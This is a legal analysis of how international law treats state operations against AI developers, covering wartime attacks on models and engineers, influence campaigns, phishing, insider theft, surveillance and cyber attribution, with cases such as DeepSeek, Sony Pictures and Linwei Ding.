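How much protection a civilian AI company has depends on how "attack" is defined. On the Israeli view, State A could keep a purely civilian chatbot offline throughout a war without the operation counting as an attack, provided State A expected no injury or physical damage, so the ban on attacking civilian objects would not apply. State A would still have to take constant care to spare civilians in its military operations, but that duty is much vaguer than the ban.

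States and experts also disagree about whether data is an "object". Most of the Tallinn experts thought it was not, because they understood objects to be visible and tangible. On that view, State A could delete a civilian developer's model weights without attacking a civilian object, as long as the deletion did not disable equipment or lead to physical harm. The ICRC argues that essential civilian records would then have less protection than the paper files they replaced. France has said that civilian content data may be protected, while Israel has said that only tangible things are objects. The dispute also affects physical strikes, because the loss of customers' data in Bahrain would count separately in judging proportionality only if data is an object or its loss causes some other recognised harm.

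Applied to the four test operations in wartime, these rules give different answers from the peacetime ones:

- Copying the weights is not an attack, because the developer's systems and files are unharmed. The law of armed conflict does not forbid espionage as such.
- Flooding the public service is probably not an attack if it recovers when the traffic stops, although the ICRC's definition could cover it.
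- Poisoning the training data may be an attack if data is an object, or if State A can foresee that the faulty model will cause injury or damage.
- Damaging the cluster is an attack, so State A may do it only if the cluster is a military objective and the expected civilian harm is not excessive.

Poisoning is especially risky when the target is a military model. State A may have good reason to corrupt the system that selects targets for State B's army, but the corrupted model could direct missiles at homes instead of barracks. If State A can foresee civilian deaths, it should have to weigh them, even though State B would fire the missiles.

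### When engineers lose their protection

A developer's engineers are civilians, even if they work in a building that State A may lawfully destroy. If a strike on the building is likely to kill them, State A must count their deaths as expected civilian harm. It may target them personally only while they take a direct part in hostilities. These rules cover violence against staff in wartime, not spying on them in peacetime.

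The ICRC's 2009 guidance, which is not binding, sets three conditions for direct participation. Hathaway, Pe’er and Vera (2025), in *Crowdsourced War*, explain them and the disputes they have caused. A person's act must meet all three:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things protected from attack.
- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in a single step, or is an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
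- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict at the other's expense.

Direct causation is usually the hardest condition of direct participation in hostilities for AI staff to meet. The ICRC treats research, design and weapons production as building up an army's capacity, which is ordinarily too remote from the harm. A Völkerrechtsblog post applies the test to Palantir and concludes that most employees remain protected, except engineers who help run a live targeting system in a current campaign, even if they do not know which strikes will follow. By the same reasoning, a researcher who trains a general-purpose model at Anthropic stays protected even if an army later uses that model.

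The Pentagon's manual takes a broader approach, citing the view that scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and at Germany's wartime rocket site at Peenemünde were important enough to be lawful targets. Schmitt, of the Tallinn project, similarly argued that Iranian nuclear scientists may qualify because their work is so important militarily. A government that expected AI to decide the war could make the same argument about a rival's best researchers.

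But the manual also says that workers in a munitions factory far from the fighting do not participate directly in hostilities. Someone who improves a commercial model that the army happens to buy resembles the factory worker more than the rocket scientist. A small team building a model specifically for targeting is closer to the rocket scientist. Even for that team, the narrower view is stronger, because a test based on importance would let each side decide which of its enemy's experts were important enough to kill.

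Hickey and colleagues warn that an adversary may make this argument about employees who refine models that identify military targets. An engineer who retrains such a model each evening on that day's drone images, for use in strikes the next morning, could well be participating directly in hostilities, even under the ICRC's test. The work is not far removed from the harm and serves a particular campaign.

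Lawyers also disagree about how long the engineer would then remain a lawful target. On the narrow view, the engineer regains protection when the evening's work ends. Critics call this a revolving door, because the engineer becomes a target again when work resumes the next evening. Israel's Supreme Court has held that someone who commits a chain of hostile acts with only short rests does not regain protection between them. Under the Pentagon's manual, anyone engaged in a pattern of direct participation likewise has no protection during the intervals. State A could then attack the engineer at home, provided the expected harm to family and neighbours was not excessive in relation to the military advantage.

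In its statement of 31 March, the IRGC told employees of the 18 companies to leave their workplaces immediately. A warning can be a proper precaution before a lawful attack, but staff who ignore it do not become participants in hostilities by staying at work. An engineer who has participated may not regain protection just by stopping. Hathaway and colleagues describe a broad approach under which the engineer would need to show the enemy a clear break with the work, and they point out that even sending that message could attract an attack.

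## Information operations and operations against staff

A state that wants to harm or exploit an AI developer in peacetime can target people instead of machines, by turning the public against the company or by deceiving, recruiting, blackmailing or watching its staff. The rules on force, intervention and sovereignty are hard to apply to these operations, because a false story damages no equipment and the people who believe it make their own decisions.

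### Two campaigns that OpenAI linked to China

OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for producing covert propaganda. OpenAI called one group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans on X and argued that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw comic strips about rising prices in a grid operator's capacity auctions, which secure enough power for peak demand, and posted them with links to genuine news stories.

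The other group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade and technology policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. Reuters' *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026) describes one in which Trump swung a hammer at a wall labelled "Global Future". The only part of either campaign aimed directly at one developer began in late 2025, when accounts that appeared to belong to the same network claimed that their ChatGPT data had leaked and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says these claims were entirely false.

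OpenAI can read what its users type, so it had better evidence of origin than an outside investigator. Both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China. The first group also uploaded work reports about building believable personas and keeping backup accounts in case a platform noticed the coordination. OpenAI concluded that this group's members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. The second group used the vocabulary of China's public security system, and one user called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not establish which institution the second group belonged to.

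The evidence about the false ChatGPT claims is weaker, because OpenAI's models had not written those posts. The company linked them to the second group by how the accounts behaved. The accounts amplified one another, and once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. This is decent evidence of a single network, but much weaker evidence of who was paying for it.

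OpenAI was also the injured party and has an interest in more data centres being built. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) noted that a sceptic would expect such a company to blame China for opposition to data centres. Independent researchers thought the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference was thin, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with the research and that China opposed "groundless attacks or smears".

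OpenAI's finding about reach is easier to trust, because the company would have benefited more from overstating how far the campaign spread. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Most of the posts drew little or no visible reaction, and no genuine account with a large following repeated the claims about stolen data.

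The electricity campaign also relied on facts that were largely true. TechSpot cites a Bloomberg analysis that found price rises of up to 267 per cent in areas near data centres. Americans were already turning strongly against data centres when the operators joined the debate. Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026) cites a national survey from June and July in which 61 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49 per cent in March.

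### Earlier campaigns against companies

OpenAI compares the false claims about ChatGPT with a 2022 campaign against Lynas, an Australian company that mines and processes rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. China dominates the industry, and Lynas was planning a processing plant in Texas with Pentagon funding. A network known as Dragonbridge or Spamouflage used fake accounts to attack the project. The accounts posed as Texans to stir up local opposition, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). The network later attacked a Canadian and an American company that had announced new production. The security company Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute both judged that the network aimed to damage China's competitors in the industry.

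OpenAI also points to the timing. China's 2021 five-year plan made rare-earth materials a priority before the attacks on Lynas, and the Communist Party had just given AI similar importance when the stories about ChatGPT appeared. The parallel makes a state motive plausible, but China's plans prioritize so many industries that it is easy to match a campaign to a plan.

The United States has also run a campaign of this kind, but a more dangerous one. Chris Bing and Joel Schectman of Reuters revealed in June 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts to discredit the Covid-19 vaccine made by Sinovac, a Chinese company. The campaign ran from 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X, most posing as Filipinos, that questioned the quality of Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the campaign targeted Muslims with claims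 that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatine and so be forbidden to them.

The first Covid-19 vaccine available in the Philippines was Sinovac's. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, far short of the government's target of 70 million. Nobody has established how much of the shortfall the American accounts caused, and supply problems and an earlier scandal over a dengue vaccine surely contributed. A senior Pentagon official confirmed to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged the vaccine, so the evidence of origin is stronger in this case than in any of the Chinese cases.

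### When propaganda breaks international law

On the narrower legal view, propaganda is lawful unless it coerces a state. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* distinguishes coercion from persuasion, criticism and propaganda, and concludes that sending propaganda into another state does not generally violate its sovereignty. It makes an exception for propaganda designed to cause civil unrest, which would probably be unlawful intervention.

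The reasoning is that an audience is free to reject a message. Governments have also long spread propaganda, usually without accusing each other of breaking the law. When the Obama administration punished Russia in December 2016 for interfering in the presidential election, it accused Moscow of violating "established international norms of behavior" but did not identify a legal rule that the fake accounts had broken. A few hundred ignored posts about electricity bills are unlikely to prompt a clear legal accusation when that operation did not.

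On the wider view, some deception is coercive and not merely persuasive. Schmitt, of the Tallinn project, has suggested that the secrecy of Russia's 2016 campaign might itself have been coercive, because voters who did not know that a foreign government was the source could not weigh the information fairly. This fits Braverman's definition of coercion as a loss of control, but it fits the Dutch definition less well, because a troll who pretends to be a neighbour does not pressure the government to do anything.

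Two governments have given examples that support part of the wider view:

- New Zealand said in 2020 that a prolonged and coordinated disinformation operation might be unlawful intervention if it significantly undermined a state's public health efforts during a pandemic.
- Germany said in 2021 that online disinformation might resemble coercion if it deliberately incited riots or civil strife and significantly disrupted an election, because its scale and effects could be comparable to supporting insurgents.

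Both governments chose examples of harm that most people would consider grave, and neither condemned covert propaganda in general. The Sinovac campaign closely fits New Zealand's example, which is awkward because New Zealand is an American ally. The campaign was coordinated, lasted more than a year, and targeted a vaccine that the Philippine government was urging people to take. New Zealand's example also requires that the campaign significantly undermined the vaccination programme, which has not been proven.

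A state that knowingly discourages people in another country from protecting themselves against a deadly disease may also violate its human rights duties regarding life and health, whether or not it has coerced their government. However, those duties may not extend to people abroad.

These are roughly the results for the four campaigns, assuming in each case that a state was responsible:

| Campaign | If only coercion counts | If covert, harmful deception can also count |
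|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | Lawful | Probably lawful, because the claims were largely true and almost nobody saw them |
| False claims about ChatGPT | Lawful | Probably lawful at this scale |
| Lynas | Lawful, unless the posts were part of pressure on the US government | Doubtful, because the campaign was covert but had no known serious effect |
| Sinovac | Probably lawful on the Dutch definition | Probably a breach if it significantly reduced vaccination |

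The Tallinn experts thought that a coercive operation could be unlawful intervention even if it failed to achieve the attacker's aim. But New Zealand's example depends on actual harm, so it would not cover a campaign with no audience.

### Truth, hidden authorship and a private target

The coercion test does not depend on whether a statement is true. A government could coerce another by threatening to publish accurate secrets, and it could publish absurd lies without coercing anybody. Falsehood matters more on the wider view, because accurate statements give people information they can use, whatever the speaker's motives. The posts about electricity prices misled readers about who was speaking, but they linked to real reporting.

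States have tried to make falsehood unlawful in itself. A 1936 League of Nations convention requires its parties to prohibit broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements the broadcaster knows, or ought to know, are incorrect. The United States never joined, and Britain and France withdrew in the 1980s. The convention shows that states can write such a rule, but it is weaker evidence that they consider themselves bound by one.

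Hidden authorship is the more troubling feature, because Americans who read the Chinese embassy's criticism of data centres under the name of a worried mother in Ohio cannot discount it as they could if the embassy had signed it. But secrecy alone is a poor test of illegality. Governments also discreetly fund foreign newspapers and activists, and under that test even an unsigned leaflet would break international law. It seems more sensible to treat hidden authorship as an aggravating factor in a harmful campaign.

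The false claims about OpenAI's users' data harm the company most directly, but a company's reputation is not ordinarily a matter reserved to its state. Although the electricity campaign named no particular developer, it concerned whether Americans should allow data centres to be built, which is a public decision. It therefore comes closer to the subject matter that the non-intervention rule protects, even though it did less direct harm to a developer.

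Suppose hospitals in State B use a developer's model to check prescriptions. In a more serious operation against the developer, State A's officers might forge a safety notice telling the hospitals that the model has begun recommending fatal doses and must be switched off at once. Patients could die in the confusion, and State B could then rely on the concern for health in New Zealand's example. If the officers instead published engineers' home addresses and urged people to attack the engineers, Germany's example would help State B only if the incitement led to something like civil strife. But the threat to the engineers' lives would raise a human rights claim by itself.

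### The objection from free expression

A broad ban on foreign propaganda would restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main UN treaty on these rights, protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A foreign state's audience holds that right, even though the state itself does not. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda, such as the *Peking Review*, until the addressee asked for it.

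Governments could also use a ban against critics at home. In 1981 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration that states must abstain from "hostile propaganda" aimed at interfering in each other's internal affairs, and Western governments voted against it. An authoritarian state could apply those words to foreign reporting on its prisons. Democracies could misuse a ban too. FDD reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate known China-linked propagandists who were trying to turn Americans against data centres, and that House Republicans raised similar concerns. An inquiry limited to foreign agents is legitimate, but most opponents of data centres are ordinary residents, who could easily come under suspicion for sharing an opinion with Chinese propagandists.

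The objection is much weaker against a rule that binds only states. In 2017 the free-expression monitors of the UN and three regional organisations declared that general bans on "false news" are incompatible with international standards. They also said that state actors should not make or sponsor statements they know to be false. A rule against governments secretly spreading dangerous falsehoods abroad would leave citizens free to say false things, and even to repeat what the government's trolls had written. It would still need a threshold of harm to keep states from litigating trivial complaints.

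### Phishing under borrowed names

Operations against staff more often begin with a friendly email than with a threat. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), an analysis by the American email security company Proofpoint, describes TA419, Proofpoint's name for a group aligned with China. Since at least April 2025, the group has tried to steal passwords from think tanks, universities, defence contractors and law firms in the United States and Japan. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee to contact a think-tank analyst who worked on AI policy.

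In July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. The first message was harmless, such as an invitation to join an invented advisory committee or to help with a Senate report on AI export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. The page passed everything the victim typed to the real Microsoft service during login, so the password and the one-time security code both worked. The attackers kept the session cookie, the small file Microsoft uses to identify a user who has already logged in, and could then use the account without another code.

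Fewer than ten people received these approaches in the recent campaign. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official, who told Reuters that the message felt "slightly, nebulously off" (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, 2026). He checked with others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor.

Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets, which matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. It inferred an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". That inference is sound, because the targets know a good deal about export controls but little about how to train a model. However, an intelligence service can help its country's developers nearly as much by learning which chips Washington plans to restrict as by stealing a technique.

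In a similar case in May 2024, a Chinese-speaking group sent malware to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation, as Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported. The small number of targets in both cases suggests careful selection, and also makes such campaigns harder to notice than mass fraudulent mail.

The African Union's test would probably make a successful theft of this kind unlawful as soon as State A's officers entered an account held on servers in State B. An effects test would probably not make it unlawful, because the victim's mailbox still works. Impersonation adds little to the case for illegality under either test. It wrongs the person whose name the attackers use, but no settled rule forbids one state's officers from impersonating another state's citizens.

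### An insider whom prosecutors could not tie to China

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and began copying its files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was recruiting him. Prosecutors said he took information about the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and he also applied to a Chinese government talent programme, according to Business Today (2026).

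In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, said he had stolen thousands of pages for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes that link to a government as the whole difference between the two charges. Espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for theft.

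The prosecutors did not need to prove that China was behind the theft, because the law concerns what the thief intended or knew. Ding had argued earlier that the espionage law could not apply because no government had sponsored him, but Chhabria rejected that argument in an order quoted by Courthouse News. The prosecution failed to prove even intent or knowledge, partly because of when Ding formed his plans and partly because of how badly he carried them out. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, say that timing and a defendant's ineptitude can both undermine proof of intent to help a foreign government.

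Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the amount as $2,500 and Business Today gives it as $25,000, both trivial compared with the value of the technology.

In October the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was still appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions are consistent with the judgment, because the theft convictions stand and most sanctions are retorsion, which needs no proof of a legal wrong. A countermeasure would require China to be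 legally responsible for what Ding did. The trial evidence is a poor basis for that finding, because a full trial could not establish that he meant to help the Chinese government.

### Recruitment, blackmail and surveillance

The developers expect more capable insiders than Ding. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people with false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the filing and the *Financial Times*' reporting on how the companies have responded.

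OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security, and divided its offices with turnstiles and separate meeting areas. Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its staff, and its national security advisory council includes a man who was twice deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

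These measures make sense for companies whose staff could take their best ideas elsewhere, but they have drawbacks. Access controls such as turnstiles make it harder for researchers to work together, and staff give up some privacy so that the company can look for spies. Hiring former intelligence officers may also make a foreign government more likely to see the company as an arm of American intelligence. That suspicion has no legal force by itself, since a former CIA officer who guards a laboratory is a private employee, but it could make the laboratory look like a more natural target.

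International law has few rules on paying an employee for secrets. The employee will usually commit a crime in State B, and State B can expel the recruiter if the recruiter is a diplomat. However, the employee's agreement does not give State A permission to operate there. State B has a stronger sovereignty claim if State A's officers recruit in person on its territory than if they approach the employee by email. Planting a device there also strengthens the claim. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. A commercial rival might also want to listen to those meetings, but if a foreign officer had placed the bug, most lawyers who accept the sovereignty rule would find a violation regardless of what it recorded.

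Blackmailing an engineer is usually not coercion under the non-intervention rule, because State A is forcing a choice on the engineer and not on State B. The engineer may have a human rights claim instead. Suppose State A threatens to arrest the engineer's parents, who still live in State A, unless the engineer copies the weights. State A's human rights obligations clearly extend to the parents because they are on its territory. The threat to them may therefore be a firmer basis for complaint than anything State A does to the engineer abroad.

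### Whether the right to privacy crosses borders

Article 17 of the ICCPR protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy and correspondence, and against unlawful attacks on their honour and reputation. A state interferes with an engineer's privacy and correspondence when it reads their messages, and it may also violate Article 17 if it damages their reputation by inventing a scandal.

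Article 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges each state to respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States holds that a person must meet both conditions, so on its reading an engineer in Shenzhen has no claim against the NSA under the treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the treaty, extends protection to anyone within a state's power or effective control, even outside its territory.

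It is harder to establish that a state controls someone whose phone it has hacked from abroad than that it controls a prisoner. The UN human rights office suggested in 2014 that a state's human rights obligations could apply if it has power over the communications infrastructure, for example by tapping or penetrating it. This reading would prevent a state from avoiding those obligations by spying from home. But many states have never accepted it, including the one most capable of such spying.

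The European Court of Human Rights avoided part of the problem in *Wieder and Guarnieri v United Kingdom* (September 2023). Joshua Wieder lived in Florida and Claudio Guarnieri in Berlin, and both worked on information technology and privacy. They complained that British intelligence might have intercepted their communications in bulk. A British tribunal had refused to examine their complaints because both men were outside the United Kingdom. The government argued that an interference with someone's privacy takes place where that person is.

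The Court disagreed because British agencies had intercepted, searched and examined the communications in Britain, so the interference took place there, wherever the applicants were. It compared this to searching a house while the owner is abroad, which would clearly fall within the state's jurisdiction. It then found that Britain had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence, because its bulk interception system lacked adequate safeguards.

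The judgment helps a researcher at an AI developer in San Francisco whose emails pass through a cable that British agencies tap in Cornwall. It is less clear that it helps if an officer in Cheltenham breaks into the researcher's laptop, because the intrusion happens abroad, even though the officer acts in Britain and will presumably read the stolen messages there. In 2020 the Court dismissed a complaint about British hacking overseas, brought by the campaign group Privacy International, without deciding the question, because the applicants had not first exhausted their remedies in Britain.

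Even if the right applies, Article 8 allows interference that has a basis in law and is necessary for purposes such as national security or the country's economic well-being. A government could argue that watching one engineer at a project it considers dangerous is much easier to justify than intercepting the messages of millions. It would find it harder to justify reading an entire research staff's private messages in the hope of finding blackmail material.

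The larger limitation is that these treaties do not bind every relevant state. China signed the ICCPR in 1998 but has never ratified it. Neither China nor the United States is a party to the European Convention, and Russia ceased to be one in 2022. An engineer at Anthropic therefore has a clearer claim against the United Kingdom and other European states than against the governments that American developers worry about most.

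## How an operation is traced to its source

Before an engineer, developer or government can complain about an operation, someone has to find out who carried it out. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes between finding the machines, the person who used them and the party ultimately responsible. An investigator who finds one of these may never find the next.

### From the machines to the people

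Suppose a developer in State B discovers that someone has copied its model weights to a server in State C. The server's internet address gives a rough location and the name of the hosting company, and the police can demand that the company disclose who rented the server, how they paid and where they logged in from. Attackers expect this, so they use false names and route their traffic through VPNs or hacked home routers. The location of the last machine therefore shows very little about who the attacker is. Investigators learn more if the same server was used to control an earlier intrusion, although two groups may have rented it from the same supplier.

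Investigators also compare the malware with older samples. A close match suggests that the same programmers wrote both, but the attackers may have bought, stolen or copied the code. A tool that has never circulated is much better evidence than one anybody can download. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* gives more weight to behaviour, tools and infrastructure choices that recur across campaigns than to surface details, which change constantly.

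Operators can reveal their identities by mistake, for example by forgetting to switch on a VPN or by using the same email account for an attack and a job application. Identifying an operator still may not show who gave the orders.

Timing and choice of target are weaker clues. Beijing shares its time zone with Singapore, Manila and Perth, so activity during Beijing office hours could also come from there, and attackers can schedule their work. A thief who takes only a model's weights and ignores customers' payment details probably wants the model, but a rival company might want it as much as a state does.

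An intelligence service may know much more if it has intercepted communications between officers planning the theft or has an informant in their unit. This is often the only evidence of who ordered the theft, and it is the evidence governments are least willing to publish.

Investigators then have to weigh rival explanations. State A's officers, a contractor, a criminal gang, a competitor or an employee may have taken the weights. A clue helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the others. Comments in State A's language would be unsurprising from its officers, its criminals or anyone who wanted to blame it. Kuehn (2023) notes that investigators rarely catch attackers in the act and mostly match the traces to groups they already know. If analysts wrongly blamed State A for one operation, they will probably blame it for the next one that leaves similar traces.

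Some clues are false flags, planted to incriminate someone else. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained data copied from North Korean malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the copied data did not fit the rest of the program, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Planting one false clue is much easier than making the code, servers, timing and behaviour all agree with it. But an accused state can dismiss any inconvenient clue as planted.

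Investigators often state their conclusions with "high confidence". In American intelligence reports, this means that the analysts have good information from several sources. The phrase describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability that the conclusion is true, and a high-confidence conclusion can still be wrong. Companies also use the phrase but have no common definition of it, so two firms with the same evidence may report different levels of confidence.

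The four test operations leave different amounts of evidence. Officers who copy weights or damage a cluster over a network have to work inside someone's systems, where they may leave tools and login records. Someone who poisons public websites may leave only an edited page. A traffic flood is also hard to trace, because it usually comes from machines whose owners know nothing about it.

### The January 2025 attacks on DeepSeek

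In January 2025, someone repeatedly flooded the services of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with traffic as its R1 model was becoming famous. DeepSeek reported "large-scale malicious attacks" on 27 January and limited new registrations, but TechTarget noted that the company did not identify the attackers.

Chinese state media were less cautious. The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said the attack came from the United States. An expert from QAX, a Chinese security company, told CCTV that all the attacking IP addresses were American.

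QAX's laboratory, XLab, gave a more complicated account in Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). All the addresses used for guessing passwords were American, but half were VPN exits, where disguised traffic rejoins the open internet, so the people using those exits could have been anywhere. The addresses used in one type of traffic-flooding attack were mostly in the United States, Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and China.

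*The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), by NSFOCUS, another Chinese security company, placed 20 per cent of the attack infrastructure in the United States, 17 per cent in Britain and 9 per cent in Australia, with more than half elsewhere. Many of the floods NSFOCUS saw relied on reflection, in which an attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim, which sees their addresses instead of the attacker's. If NSFOCUS counted those addresses, its percentages mostly show where the misused servers were.

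The timing does little to identify the attackers either. XLab found that the attacks on 28 January peaked between three and four in the morning in Beijing, which is early afternoon in New York and evening in western Europe. An attacker in China could also have been awake then. NSFOCUS inferred that the attackers were a professional team because they quickly followed DeepSeek to new internet addresses. But this took little skill, since anyone can get a website's current address by looking up its name.

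Two botnets, RapperBot and HailBot, joined the attack on 30 January. A botnet is a network of hacked devices controlled by one operator. XLab said in Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) that the operators of both sold attacks as a service and that each botnet hit more than 100 targets a day. *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* (2025), by Antiy, a third Chinese security company, traced both botnets to Mirai, a program whose source code leaked in 2016. Criminals around the world have adapted that code, so it is hard to link a botnet to its operator.

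HailBot displays the words "hail china mainland" when it runs, and Antiy concluded that its makers wanted to frame China. That is possible, but nobody is likely to have planted the phrase with DeepSeek in mind, because it gave the botnet its name and Antiy's older sample dates from February 2024.

In August 2025, prosecutors charged an American, Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with running RapperBot. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes how investigators obtained the hosting records of a control server, which led them to a PayPal account, a Gmail address and finally Google searches for news about RapperBot. A year later, Foltz signed an agreement to plead guilty, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026).

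The case gives the Chinese accusation some support, since an American resident supplied part of the attack traffic. But Foltz sold attacks to customers, some of whom extorted money from online businesses, including gambling sites in China. He wiped the logs about once a week, and the attack data that investigators recovered begin in April 2025, too late to show who ordered the attack on DeepSeek. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* does not mention DeepSeek, but it lists an American government network among the victims. Military investigators took up the case because the botnet had attacked Defense Department addresses.

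The evidence shows that someone attacked DeepSeek persistently and eventually hired criminal botnets. An extortionist, a competitor, a vandal attracted by the headlines or an intelligence service could have done that. The evidence therefore does not support an accusation against the United States or any other state, but it does not rule out state involvement, because a government that wanted to stay hidden could have hired the same services.

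### The Sony Pictures hack

The attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014 gave investigators much more evidence, because the intruders had been inside the company's network. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace claimed responsibility. Sony was due to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader, shortly after the attack.

The FBI blamed the North Korean government the following month. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave three technical reasons. The malware shared code, encryption methods and other features with earlier North Korean malware. IP addresses written into it had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools also resembled those used against South Korean banks and media outlets in 2013. The FBI said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources and methods.

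Many specialists were not convinced. Schneier (2014), in *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, called such clues circumstantial and easy to fake. He suggested that the attackers might have been independent North Korean hackers, a disgruntled insider, or outsiders who took up the North Korean theme only after the press raised it. North Korea's government might also have taken over an operation that others had begun. Schneier accepted that American intelligence might have much better evidence, but noted that the US government had sounded equally sure about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

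In January 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, added that some of the hackers' emails had come from IP addresses used exclusively by North Korea. This claim was more specific, but Slate (2015) objected that the public had only Comey's word for it. Later that month the *New York Times* revealed what may have been the real basis for the accusation. According to CNN's *NSA hacking since 2010 led U.S. to blame North Korea* (2015), the National Security Agency had been breaking into North Korean networks since 2010 and tracking the government's hackers. Lawfare, a national security law website, quoted the newspaper's description of the agency's malware in those networks as an "early warning radar".

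Detailed evidence first became public in September 2018, when prosecutors released a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks* says that Park worked for a front company affiliated with North Korean military intelligence. Investigators had connected the Sony attack to others through shared email and social media accounts, aliases and code. Some of the accounts used against Sony were also used to send messages to American defence contractors, at times from North Korean addresses. The supporting affidavit, by the FBI agent Nathan Shields, runs to more than 170 pages.

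The complaint makes several of Schneier's alternatives much less likely, because an insider or an opportunist would have had no obvious reason to share accounts with people attacking banks and defence contractors. The published evidence was thin in 2014, as sceptics said at the time, but they were probably wrong about who carried out the attack. But no court has tested the case. Prosecutors need only probable cause to bring a complaint, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018), Park was unlikely ever to be arrested.

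### AI companies as investigators

Governments can intercept communications and compel companies to hand over records. Security firms see attacks on many customers at once. AI developers can read what attackers type into their models, as OpenAI did with the Chinese propagandists, and often see the stolen material.

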